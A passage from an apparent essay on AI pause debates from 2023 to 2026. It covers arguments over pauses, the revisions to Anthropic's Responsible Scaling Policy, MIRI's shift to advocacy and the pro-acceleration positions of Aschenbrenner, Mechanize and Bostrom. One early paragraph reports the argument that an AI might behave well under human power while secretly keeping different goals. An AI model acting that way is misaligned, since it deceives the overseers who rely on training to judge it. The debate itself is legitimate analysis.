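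The few alignment researchers Alexander asked said they still had plenty of work to do on GPT-4. This weakens her argument about a short pause more than her argument about a long one, since they would presumably finish that work eventually. Another reader pointed out that the failure of MIRI's theory does not show that the newer methods work. If alignment is as hard as MIRI believed, MIRI's approach was always likely to fail, and the same may be true of RLHF.

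Belrose was optimistic about the newer methods. She thought GPT-4 was already fairly well aligned, and that neural networks should be easier to align than children or animals because researchers can see and change every connection inside them. The usual training algorithm works out how each connection affects the result and adjusts it. If an AI were secretly planning murder, she argued, the plan would do nothing to improve its scores, so training would tend to remove it. Several readers answered that an AI might say nice things because people had power over it while keeping different goals. Good behaviour in training would then be weak evidence of its goals, they argued, and neither side persuaded the other.

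Her practical objection was that only some countries would pause. The least careful researchers would then move to countries that hadn't paused or work for them remotely, and the governments of those countries would invest heavily to catch up. In the countries that did pause, safety research would need official permission, and when to lift the pause would become a political fight that had little to do with safety. She also expected chips to keep improving during the pause, which would make progress dangerously fast once it ended.

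Manheim called this a "giant straw man". He was not proposing that a few countries pause for a while and then remove all limits, and he agreed that such a pause would be bad. Belrose replied that she had understood him but did not believe he would get the global agreement he was counting on. Without it, she argued, the world might end up with the partial pause they both disliked.

Manheim and a commenter, Gerald Monroe, debated whether such agreements are possible. Monroe offered to bet up to $1,000 that nobody could name a powerful, profitable or militarily useful technology that the world had effectively banned in the past 150 years. Manheim named human cloning and CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, but admitted that neither was exactly what Monroe had in mind. CFCs are the better example because many industries depended on them, but those industries could switch to a more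 expensive substitute, and superintelligence has no obvious substitute. Manheim later said Monroe had convinced him that a full moratorium would be harder than he had argued, but not that it was practically impossible.

Belrose would have opposed a global pause even if it had worked. She put the chance that enforcing one would lead to tyranny at 30% to 40%, and the risk of catastrophe from an alignment failure at only 1% to 2%. Suppose a pause would halve the risk from AI, and that permanent tyranny is as bad as extinction. By her estimates, the pause would lower the risk from AI by about one percentage point and raise the risk of tyranny by at least 30. Even by Alexander's estimate of a 20% risk from AI, it would lower that risk by only ten points. If the risk of tyranny is 30%, such a pause is worthwhile only if the risk from AI is above 60%, but that threshold falls to 4% if the risk of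 tyranny is 2%.

Manheim therefore asked what she meant by a pause that worked, since a world body with its own army is very different from an ordinary treaty with inspectors. She answered that such a treaty had some chance of working, but that a working ban would probably need global government. Manheim could not think of many treaties that had backfired, and Alexander thought it was silly to worry about a world dictatorship, because global treaties usually fail by being too weak.

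Barnett was worried about a pause that nobody could end. He saw a 10% to 50% chance that legal restrictions with no fixed end date would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years, and pointed to nuclear power stations, which America almost stopped building for decades. Alexander took this seriously because he thought a future without AI had a more than 50% chance of ending in death or severe decline within a century, for example through engineered diseases. But this is an argument against never building AI, and he still thought that short, carefully designed pauses could greatly improve the odds.

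Belrose convinced Manheim that the two sides mostly wanted the same things and disagreed about what would happen. Manheim found this encouraging because new evidence about alignment ought to bring the two sides closer together.

Other critics worried more about how campaigning would affect the communities themselves. Ngo feared that AI safety would come to resemble the parts of the environmental movement that opposed nuclear power. He said that somebody at a safety event had called a friend of his "worse than Hitler", and that others hesitated to pay for ChatGPT. He wanted the best researchers to join the field to understand the models. A reader asked him to state more prominently that he worked for OpenAI, recalling that working at Google had made the reader much fonder of advertisements for a while. Ngo made the change within the hour. Another reader said he could have told the opposite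 story, in which friendly technical research achieved too little and drew talent into the race, while a mass movement won laws and funding.

Clare (2023), in *Pausing AI might be good policy, but it's bad politics*, thought campaigners had chosen the wrong slogan. He wrote that people who block new housing rarely say they are against building, and instead ask for affordable, attractive homes that leave room for birds, which is hard to argue with. Another essay on the Effective Altruism Forum objected to such tactics. It accused people of "lying for personal gain" when they hid their real beliefs about AI to gain influence, and blamed that habit for the movement's ties to DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

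Elmore thought the movement preferred private influence partly out of snobbery. In June 2025, someone guessed in a discussion with her that most effective altruists and rationalists would still oppose a pause, though they also disliked the race between AI companies. Elmore replied in *Holly_Elmore's Quick takes* that they saw themselves as a technocratic elite and did not want to be humble grassroots organisers, though neither she nor the other person had polling data.

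## 2023 to February 2026: promises to pause under set conditions

In September 2023, while people on the EA Forum were debating pauses, Anthropic promised to pause under conditions it set itself. This kind of promise is an if-then commitment. If a model reaches a specified capability, the developer must have specified safeguards in place or delay the model.

Conditional pauses appealed to people who disagreed about whether to pause immediately. Suppose a sceptic gives the next generation of models a 5% chance of being able to help a novice make a biological weapon, and a more worried colleague gives it 60%. An immediate one-year pause would delay AI's benefits by a year. With a promise to pause for a year only if models can do this, the sceptic expects an average delay of about two and a half weeks. Her colleague still gets a pause in the case where he thinks it is needed. This works only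 if they can tell when a model has the ability, and if the developer keeps its promise even when that becomes expensive.

Holden Karnofsky, who had sat on OpenAI's board for Open Philanthropy, developed the idea in 2023 with the testing non-profit METR.

### The first policy

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), dated 19 September 2023, Anthropic (2023) made "a public commitment to a concrete framework" for managing catastrophic risks. The policy defined these as large-scale devastation, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without the model.

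The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 covered the models of the time. ASL-3 required stronger protection against misuse and theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained network. Anthropic would test its models each time their effective computing power grew fourfold, and at least every three months if it was improving them in other ways. The tests had to leave a margin so that a model would not cross a dangerous threshold before the next round. If a model reached a threshold, Anthropic needed the next level of safeguards before going further.

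Anthropic said in its announcement that the system "implicitly requires" a temporary pause in training whenever scaling outstrips the company's ability to follow its safety procedures. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, the company said it was adopting the policy "unilaterally" and called the promise to pause perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

According to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), an analysis for the research group GovAI, a footnote allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. The promise was also vaguest where it would be hardest to keep, because Anthropic had not yet written the ASL-4 safeguards and warned that they might depend on unsolved research problems.

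When Anthropic replaced the policy, it described four ways it had hoped the policy would help (Anthropic, 2026). Staff would treat safeguards as a requirement for launching a model, and so build them faster. Rivals would adopt similar policies, which could become industry standards and then law. When a model crossed a threshold, Anthropic would use the evidence to persuade other companies and governments that the danger was real. By the time models needed safeguards that no single company could provide, governments would be ready to help.

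### Did conditional promises displace calls to stop?

In *We're Not Ready*, published in October 2023, Karnofsky wrote that the world would pause immediately if it were up to him, but that he was less sure a partial pause would help. He liked scaling policies because people who saw much less risk than he did could also support them, and he expected this wider agreement to make good regulation easier to get. He opened the essay by disclosing that he had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife, Daniela Amodei.

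That month Connor Leahy, who ran the AI safety company Conjecture, and his colleague Gabe published an attack on such policies. They complained that many people in AI safety endorsed these policies far more loudly than they voiced their private belief that progress towards AGI should stop. As a result, people kept telling the two men that they were a minority even among those worried about AI, and that there was an acceptable way to keep scaling. Dario Amodei had used Anthropic's policy to present a moratorium as an extreme position, and the Alignment Research Center, where METR began, had called its own proposal a "pragmatic middle ground".

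One reader replied that someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 can honestly campaign for $15, as long as they don't hide their preference. Another asked whether most people at the companies really wanted everything to stop, and worried that Leahy and Gabe would mistake sincere disagreement for dishonesty.

A third reader, who didn't fully share their view, offered some evidence for it. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, a senator quoted Sam Altman's old statement that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, but then asked about jobs, and Altman answered about jobs. Another witness, Gary Marcus, pointed out that this was not Altman's worst fear, and Altman then spoke only of "significant harm to the world". Amodei had implied on a podcast that he put the chance of catastrophe at 10% to 25%, but he did not tell the Senate.

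This is fair criticism of two chief executives. It applies much less to safety researchers in general, and Karnofsky had openly stated his preference for a pause. But scaling policies could have displaced calls to slow down even if everyone was honest. Oliver Habryka argued in 2026 that the movement had faced a choice three years earlier. It could ask governments to limit the computing power used in training, or it could build tests for dangerous abilities and persuade companies to make promises based on the results. He guessed that about 60% of the field's talent and money went to the second plan. Others thought his estimate was too high, and a member of METR's staff said only two or three of its employees had come from full-time jobs in technical safety. Nobody knows whether the same people could have won limits on training. Habryka had never expected much political support for such limits.

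### What the promises achieved

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. To meet the standard, it had built classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check users' requests and the model's answers and block help with chemical and biological weapons. Karnofsky, who had joined the company mainly to work on the policy, believes Anthropic would not have protected its models this well without the policy. Many departments had to cooperate, including some whose customers complained when the classifiers blocked harmless requests. Karnofsky is less certain that the result justified the effort. He is judging a project he worked on, but his account is specific and consistent with how deadlines usually affect large organisations.

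OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted policies broadly similar to Anthropic's within months, and Williams and Freund count 11 companies that followed in all. Governments then wrote parts of the idea into law. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act all require leading developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Under the European code, companies should also proceed only if the risks are acceptable, though they largely make that judgement themselves.

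The thresholds worked badly. By early 2026 Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But passing these tests didn't show that a novice could make a weapon. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were ambiguous. More powerful models had also appeared by the time such studies finished. The company added the safeguards as a precaution, but its uncertainty about the risk gave it a weak case to present to governments.

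The same thing happened with AI research. Anthropic had set a threshold, called AI R&D-4, for a model that could do all the work of one of its entry-level remote researchers. On 10 February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than the company would like.

Anthropic also changed its rules over time. Its review of the first year found that it had finished one set of tests three days late and had designed another without the required margin. It called the risk minimal, and in the next version of the rules it lengthened the testing interval from three months to six and dropped the fixed margin. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, it narrowed the security standard so that it no longer covered any sophisticated insiders, meaning staff who might steal a model. Each change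 was small and Anthropic gave a plausible reason for it, but because the company wrote its own rules, it could always change one it was about to break.

Karnofsky came to think that the old policy also distorted the company's judgement. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have done the company enormous harm, so everyone had a reason to conclude that it hadn't. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that within two years its models would cross thresholds generally understood to require protection against state-backed thieves. Karnofsky saw no way to provide that protection in time without pausing, possibly for years, or accepting restrictions that would slow the company just as much. A report by the research organisation RAND described its highest level of security as "currently not possible" and said that reaching it would probably require help from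 the national security community.

Anthropic had hoped that governments would act as the danger became clearer, but American policy had turned towards competitiveness and economic growth instead.

### Version 3.0

Until February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) opened with a "public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that would keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic removed this promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February. It also dropped the AI R&D-4 threshold, which would have required the company to explain in detail how it had dealt with the risk that its models might pursue their own goals.

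Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep its ASL-3 protections. It now recommends stronger measures for the whole industry, including security that could stop most theft by states, but says it cannot commit to following them alone.

Anthropic added two kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals meant to be ambitious but achievable, such as keeping central records of all important AI development and using AI to search them for signs of trouble. Anthropic publicly grades its own progress, but the goals are not binding. Every three to six months, it also publishes a Risk Report with its view of the overall danger from its models, including some used only internally. An outside expert has to review the report only if it covers an extremely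 capable model and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version.

Anthropic still promises to delay its models in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, which the company defined as one that could produce two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, in one year.

If Anthropic has such a model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it promises to wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. If a competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a serious effort to match it but may continue in the meantime.

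This leaves out a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which is probably the most likely situation and the one people fear most. Version 3.0 does not require Anthropic to delay in such a race. If Anthropic goes ahead partly because its rivals are dangerous too, it must explain this in a Risk Report, along with what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the rivals are a major reason for the decision, Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

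### Could pausing alone make the world less safe?

Anthropic said it made the change because the danger depends on what all developers do. It argued that if one developer stopped while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research and influence events. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

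Suppose, for illustration, that five developers each have an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is 41%. If one stops and the others carry on unchanged, it falls to 34%. Stopping would therefore make the world less safe only if it raised each remaining developer's risk from 10% to more than about 12.3%. That increase is not large, and losing a company that publishes safety research and pressures its rivals to copy it might conceivably be enough to cause it. But Anthropic published no estimate of this effect, and its staff are badly placed to judge how much worse the world would be without their own company.

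The example also shows why "our rivals are dangerous too" is a risky excuse. If each of the five developers has a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is 92%, and one developer stopping lowers it by only about 5 points, compared with almost 7 when each has a 10% chance. A company that looks only at its own contribution can therefore find less reason to stop as everyone's models become more dangerous. All five can make the same calculation, although together they are responsible for the whole risk.

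Karnofsky defended the new policy partly on political grounds. He expected that Anthropic would look deluded if it stopped alone and raised the alarm in the climate of 2026, and that its competitors would then raise money and recruit more easily. He compared this to a game where the player who is winning can most credibly offer a draw. Williams and Freund thought a pause would have been a credible signal of danger that might have pushed others to act. No leading company had paused alone, so both views were guesses. Another critic objected to Anthropic's division of developers into responsible and irresponsible, arguing that caution depends on what a developer does and that there is little reason to keep calling one cautious if it goes as fast as its careless rival.

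Karnofsky's views had changed less than the policy had. He still thought governments should restrain AI, and he was sad that so few people in power wanted regulation he considered sufficient. But he now aimed for the greatest reduction in risk per unit of "business pain", and thought that rigid promises often caused a lot of it for little added safety. He thought the lack of political will was even worse news for people who wanted to pause immediately. Habryka disagreed. He thought support for slowing AI was about where he had expected it to be in 2023, or perhaps slightly higher, and he had wanted early restrictions mainly because they would make later ones easier.

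Williams and Freund viewed version 3.0 rather negatively at first, but more positively as they studied it. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they preferred that it admit this rather than make a promise it would not keep. They still worried that other companies would weaken their own policies without publishing anything like the new reports. They also argued that if the problem really is collective, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for regulation.

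### Later versions

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July.

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Safety levels and the promise to pause |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | More flexible testing, a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, a broader exception for reckless rivals |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Two separate AI research thresholds, and a new one for help with state weapons programmes |
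| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Narrower ASL-3 security standard |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | No general promise to pause, new Roadmap and Risk Reports |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | A statement that Anthropic may pause in other situations too |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Power for the Trust to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revised threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
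| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Revised AI research threshold, fewer staff guaranteed to see unredacted reports |

None of these revisions restored the old promise. In the July text, Anthropic writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" even outside the situations it lists. This is a reply to readers who thought the company had ruled out a pause, but it commits Anthropic only to considering one.

The AI research threshold proved especially hard to define. Under version 3.4, Anthropic's models cross it if they could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. They also cross it if the pace of AI progress doubles, or Anthropic expects it to, as long as AI doing the research is a plausible cause and further acceleration seems likely. For example, if computing power and algorithms each normally improve threefold a year, the combined gain is ninefold.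 Doubling the pace would fit two years of progress into one, for an 81-fold gain. The threshold is not crossed if AI only makes up for a slowdown elsewhere and overall progress stays steady.

In November 2026 Anthropic decided that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's filing for its planned share sale, which based the decision on the models it expected to build, not those it already had. On 30 November Anthropic said it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It had not stopped developing them. Amodei, in an essay from the same month, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", although he wanted it to slow down.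 On 2 December Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as its current policy.

### Was it a promise?

When Anthropic dropped the promise to pause, many people accused it of breaking its word. Karnofsky replied that a voluntary pause had never been a main goal of scaling policies. He had wanted them to make companies work harder on safeguards, to test rules that governments could later adopt, and to build agreement about the risks.

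His earlier writing mostly supports him. In 2023 he presented conditional pausing as a route to regulation. In a later report on if-then commitments, he suggested that companies include an escape clause for cases where someone ignoring the rules was close to building a more capable model. METR had proposed a similar clause from the start, provided that any company using it openly admitted that its scaling was no longer safe.

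But Karnofsky did not work at Anthropic when it made its promises, and employees who did described them differently. Habryka reports that on more than a dozen occasions, employees told him the policy bound the company to the mast, meaning that it would hold Anthropic to its commitments even when it was tempted to break them. They often said this when he complained that Anthropic had gone back on its supposed promise not to push the frontier. Some told him they were ready to pause if they couldn't protect their models from hackers working for a state. Habryka made an exception for Karnofsky, whose statements to him had been consistent throughout.

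*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), by the blogger thezvi, quotes a public exchange about when Anthropic would pause. A critic complained that the policy did not make this clear. Anthropic's Evan Hubinger answered that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read the policy. After the policy changed, Hubinger said he had meant only that the text stated the conditions, and that he had not promised Anthropic would never change them. He added that his case for scaling policies had always depended on their becoming law, which he now thought extremely unlikely.

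Someone who reads "we commit to pause" will not usually take it to mean "we commit to pause until we change this document", even though Hubinger is right about his literal words and the policy always allowed for revision. Anthropic had also told the British government that it was adopting the policy unilaterally. From October 2024 the exception for reckless rivals was broader, but weaker safeguards still counted as a departure from the rule, which Anthropic would have to acknowledge while pressing the American government to act. Karnofsky's account is therefore a good guide to what he intended, but not to what Anthropic led people to expect. He has partly conceded this, writing that he wished the first policy had not given such a strong impression of unilateral commitments.

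It is harder to tell how many people relied on the promise. One critic said people had made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky asked who had promised what to whom, and said he had seen few specific cases. Ruben Bloom, who works on LessWrong, recalled that Anthropic staff had defended their jobs to him by citing first the company's restraint at the frontier and later the RSP. His account shows that employees used the policy to reassure people, but not that anyone took a job because of it.

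Few critics wanted Anthropic to keep the promise simply because it had made it. Habryka thought the old policy was so unworkable that the company should never have published it, and that it was right to drop it. He still wanted people to hold Anthropic responsible, since nobody can rely on a promise that a company can break without consequences. Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, said the company had wrongly predicted the political environment of 2026.

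Critics also pointed to the financial interests of people at Anthropic. One critic was astonished that long discussions of version 3.0 hardly mentioned that Amodei and, through his marriage, Karnofsky stood to become billionaires when Anthropic went public. Habryka added that the senior employees who had reassured him were now worth at least tens of millions of dollars. He also said the policy had made it more socially acceptable to work at Anthropic.

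The timing fits both self-interest and an honest change of mind. The promise helped Anthropic's reputation while it was easy to keep, and the company withdrew it before it could force a long and expensive pause. An honest person who had expected governments to act, and then saw that they wouldn't, might also have made the same decision then. Karnofsky says he has written a private document describing the circumstances in which he thinks Anthropic should pause alone, and that he may turn it into something public. If he published it before those circumstances arose, outsiders could check whether he and the company stood by it, which could help them tell which explanation is right.

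## 2024 to 2026: some call for a halt, others for more speed

Conditional promises like Anthropic's were a compromise between people who wanted AI development to stop and people who wanted it to continue. Meanwhile, some of the best-known members of the AI risk communities were moving towards one side or the other. Yudkowsky and Bostrom came to disagree especially strongly. They had belonged to the same mailing list in the 1990s, and by 2002 both had argued for getting superintelligence early. In September 2025 Yudkowsky published a book that called for a worldwide ban on superintelligence. Within five months Bostrom had published a paper arguing that, if only people alive today count, even a high risk of extinction is often worth accepting to get superintelligence soon.

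### MIRI puts advocacy ahead of research

In January 2024 MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. MIRI wanted major governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than people until humanity understood it far better and could keep it away from malicious or careless developers. In May, *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (Duleba, 2024) stated the goal more bluntly as convincing major powers to "shut down the development of frontier AI systems worldwide".

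MIRI had shifted its hopes from alignment research to governments, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were better than some of its staff had expected. Those staff now thought developers might reach world-destroying AI with few or no new ideas. In an autumn 2023 poll of most MIRI researchers, the median estimate was that AGI was nine years away. Politics also looked more promising. Yudkowsky's 2023 essay was the most-read page on TIME's website for a week, and at a Senate forum on AI that Bourgon attended, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened by asking the guests for their probability of doom.

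MIRI still thought advocacy was "very unlikely to save us", but considered every other plan it knew of even less likely to work. It said that banning superintelligence forever would be an enormous tragedy. Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, thought people should first find ways to make humans more intelligent, then leave alignment to those smarter humans.

Lisa Thiergart, a member of MIRI's staff, disagreed in a footnote. She thought MIRI was best at research, and that government advisers and company leaders needed technical evidence more than the public needed philosophical arguments. She did not expect much regulation within one to three years, and she was largely right about the American government.

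The best reply to MIRI came from a reader who doubted that the technical problem was hopeless. The reader estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches to it, and that many of them shared the same assumptions. Physicists likewise spent decades looking for the ether because they assumed absolute rest, and Einstein made rapid progress once he dropped that assumption. MIRI's failure is therefore good evidence against its own approach but weaker evidence against untried ones. However, the reader's argument shows only that a breakthrough could come quickly, and MIRI needed one within about nine years.

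Another reader worried that if alignment appeared to go well for a few years, people might stop listening to MIRI about everything else. Someone at MIRI replied that MIRI emphasised how difficult alignment is because this was true and because its case depended on it. The person added that they would be much less eager for governments to intervene if they did not think alignment was difficult.

Self-interest does not explain MIRI's change well. MIRI had recruited its staff largely for technical work, and a reader of its announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum wondered whether those employees could switch to public outreach. At the end of 2024, MIRI had about two years of reserves and was unsure about funding after that (MIRI, 2024). A dramatic message may attract donors, but MIRI had also stopped claiming that somebody there might solve the problem.

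### A prohibition with two conditions

Yudkowsky and Soares took the case for a halt to the general public in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. According to Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), they want countries to ban advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms, under a treaty with no end date. They still want superintelligence to be built eventually, and suggest creating a team of genetically engineered geniuses to help do it safely.

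In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would last until there was strong public support and a broad scientific consensus that superintelligence would be developed safely and controllably, so it could be permanent. Hinton and Bengio signed the statement, as did Prince Harry and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon.

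That change put the burden of proof on developers, as people who expect catastrophe by default would want. But the statement did not say who would decide whether scientists agreed, or how much disagreement would block a consensus. The first condition is also hard to meet in practice, because nobody knows how to run a small-scale test of superintelligence, the way a drug company tests a medicine on a few hundred volunteers before selling it to millions. Scientists might never agree that superintelligence was safe without studying something close to it, and whoever had permission to build that would be ahead of everyone else. A supporter could accept all this and still think the present arrangement is worse, since companies are trying to build superintelligence without meeting either condition.

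### From open models to limits

In 2023 Connor Leahy attacked scaling policies for making continued development look acceptable, but he had earlier helped give powerful models away. In 2020 he co-founded EleutherAI, a volunteer group that set out to reproduce GPT-3 and publish the result. He argued on the group's blog in 2021 that OpenAI had already done the important damage by showing that larger models work, and that nobody could take that knowledge back. He also argued that models of GPT-3's size were not dangerous enough to threaten humanity, and that safety researchers outside the big companies needed models to study.

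Leahy founded Conjecture in 2022 and by 2023 was campaigning for limits on how powerful AI could become. His view of how dangerous the models were had changed. He had argued for openness only for models of about GPT-3's size, so he could oppose it for stronger ones without contradicting himself. But nobody can recall a published model, and an open-source project teaches people methods they can reuse at a larger scale.

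He also had a commercial interest, but it is hard to say which way it influenced him. A cap on the largest training runs would hurt OpenAI and Google much more than Conjecture, but telling investors that governments should stop the race to AGI probably makes it harder for an AI company to raise money.

Nora Belrose, who also worked at EleutherAI, reached the opposite conclusion. In an interview for *Big Picture AI Safety*, a study from the research group FAR AI, she put the chance of an AI takeover at around 1% and the chance of extreme and permanent inequality at around 5%. She saw open models as a defence against such inequality because they let everyone benefit from AI. She added that open models take revenue from OpenAI and so might slow it down, but this argument looks weak now that investors have given the leading companies so much money. Her argument about inequality is the best reply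 to Leahy for anyone who shares her estimates, but giving everyone the model is a poor defence if a takeover is much more likely than she thinks.

### Betting on the race

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on alignment at OpenAI until it dismissed him in spring 2024. That June he published "Situational Awareness", a 165-page essay. Its central claim was that AI might do the work of AI researchers by around 2027 and then start to improve itself, according to a summary by the stockbroker Interactive Brokers. Aschenbrenner based this on how fast computing power and algorithms had been improving. He argued that the United States had to stay ahead of China, protect its laboratories' secrets from spies, and eventually bring AI development under a government project.

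Aschenbrenner had argued for speed before. Bostrom's paper describes his 2020 model, in which faster economic growth could improve humanity's long-run chances of survival, even if it raised the risk in the short term. In the model, faster growth shortens the period when people can build terrible weapons but aren't yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. By 2024 he had added two premises, that superintelligence was only a few years away and that the careless rival was the Chinese government.

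MIRI held a similar view of timelines but wanted everyone to stop. Aschenbrenner argued that a healthy American lead would leave time for safety work at the critical moment. That is reasonable if the lead exists, but a public essay urging the US government to race may also prompt China to speed up, which would erase the lead his plan depends on.

In September 2024 he founded a hedge fund, also called Situational Awareness. According to the cryptocurrency news site ForkLog, its first backers included Patrick and John Collison, Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, all of whom had also invested in Leahy's Conjecture. ForkLog cites a return of 47% after fees in the first half of 2025, compared with about 6% for the S&P 500. Goldman (2025) reported in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy* that the fund was managing $1.5 billion by October 2025. Fortune (2026) described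 its strategy as a bet that electricity and computing power would be the bottlenecks in the AI boom.

Critics could say that Aschenbrenner profits from the race he recommended, but his fund also held options that would pay off if AI chip stocks fell. In spring 2026 the fund disclosed positions of $13.68 billion. *Every Position in Leopold Aschenbrenner's Q1 2026 13F* (2026) shows that these included options covering $8.46 billion of shares, without which the total was about $5.2 billion. In July, Roytburg reported in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* (2026) that the fund had "nearly blew up" days before his wedding. His investments show that he took his forecast seriously, since he could lose a great deal if he was wrong. They are much weaker evidence about whether racing China is wise, because an investor can make money from a race that he ought to oppose.

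Elon Musk's change of position was less abrupt than it looks. He signed the pause letter in March 2023 and announced xAI in July, saying he would pause advanced AI if he could but did not think it realistic. He and Altman had used the same race argument when they founded OpenAI. The letter's failure can't have first convinced him, because he had registered xAI on 9 March, about two weeks before the letter's date. A six-month halt on models stronger than GPT-4 would also not have hurt xAI, which had no model. But in 2024 he supported California's SB 1047, which would have applied to xAI as well. The simplest explanation is that he had feared AI for years, wanted rules for everyone, and always preferred to have his own company in case no rules came.

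### "Whether we like it or not"

In spring 2025 three researchers from Epoch AI, a non-profit that measures trends in AI, founded Mechanize. The three, Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, had warned in 2023 that a pause could become impossible to end. The company makes simulated workplaces where AI agents can learn to do jobs, starting with software engineering. It aims to fully automate the economy, and Tech Newsday's *San Francisco Firm Says It Out Loud* (2025) quotes Besiroglu saying he wanted to "make that happen as fast as possible".

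Fortune reported that Holly Elmore of PauseAI told him, "You are a traitor." She was angry that someone who had spent years studying AI's effects would now speed it up. The blogger thezvi, in *You Better Mechanize*, rejected the founders' beliefs but thought those beliefs fully explained the decision. The founders expected AGI to take relatively long, didn't mind some outcomes that he minded very much, and thought the problems would be remarkably easy to solve and no harder if AI came faster. Barnett, at least, had not changed sides, since he had already argued against long pauses. A fairer complaint is about the use of Epoch's expertise, which funders worried about AI risk had helped pay for.

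The founders defended themselves that October in an essay, *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025). They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, which reaches the bottom even if people put barriers in its way. As evidence, they point out that inventors often make the same discovery independently, as when Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult both found the modern way to smelt aluminium in 1886. They add that societies with no contact develop similar technologies and institutions. When Cortés reached Mexico, the Aztecs already had irrigation, currency, tax collectors and cities laid out in grids.

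They also address the objection that countries have restricted nuclear power. Other fuels do the same job, they argue, so countries lost little by giving it up. Nuclear weapons have no substitute, and many countries built them. Human cloning seems to be an exception, but they say it would take decades to give anyone an advantage, so the ban has hardly been tested. They conclude that no country will be able to give up AI because its gains would be quick and enormous. For the same reason, they expect fully automatic systems to replace tools that merely help people. For example, even a better vacuum cleaner needs a person to operate it in every room, while a factory can make a thousand robots that clean on their own.

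This is a good argument that a permanent ban would be very hard to keep. It doesn't show that nobody can affect the timing, and the essay concedes that "delaying or regulating its use may be possible". Examples of simultaneous discovery also leave out inventions that people could have made sooner, such as a drug from Fleming's mould. The founders estimate that enough computing power for GPT-4 became available around 2020, two years before OpenAI trained it. If their argument were as strong as they suggest, and new technology always arrived that soon after it became possible, their own start-up couldn't bring it forward by much.

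Several critics disputed the idea that nobody steers technology. In *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, Kulveit agreed that humanity is not a very coordinated agent at present but argued that it could become one and then choose its technologies. Luke Drago, co-founder of the start-up Workshop Labs, defended Bostrom's old idea of choosing which technologies come first, and wrote in *Technocalvinism* that this is achievable. keller largely agreed with the founders about technology, but noted in *Water Above the Ocean* that they argued at length that automation was coming and gave only a paragraph and a half to the claim that it would be good. The second claim matters because someone who believes that automation is inevitable but dreadful has good reason to delay it.

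Barnett and colleagues name some benefits, chiefly medical cures that could greatly extend billions of lives. The essay ends with a notice that the company is hiring. Its founders have a financial interest in other people accepting their conclusion soon, although they had reached much of it before they started the company.

### Counting only people who are alive now

Bostrom developed the medical argument in detail. He notes that about 170,000 people die every day, and replies to Yudkowsky and Soares that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die.

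His first model assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, medicine would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, for whom the yearly risk of death is so low that the average remaining life would be about 1,400 years. If p is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it immediately increases life expectancy when

(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40,

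which holds whenever p is below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

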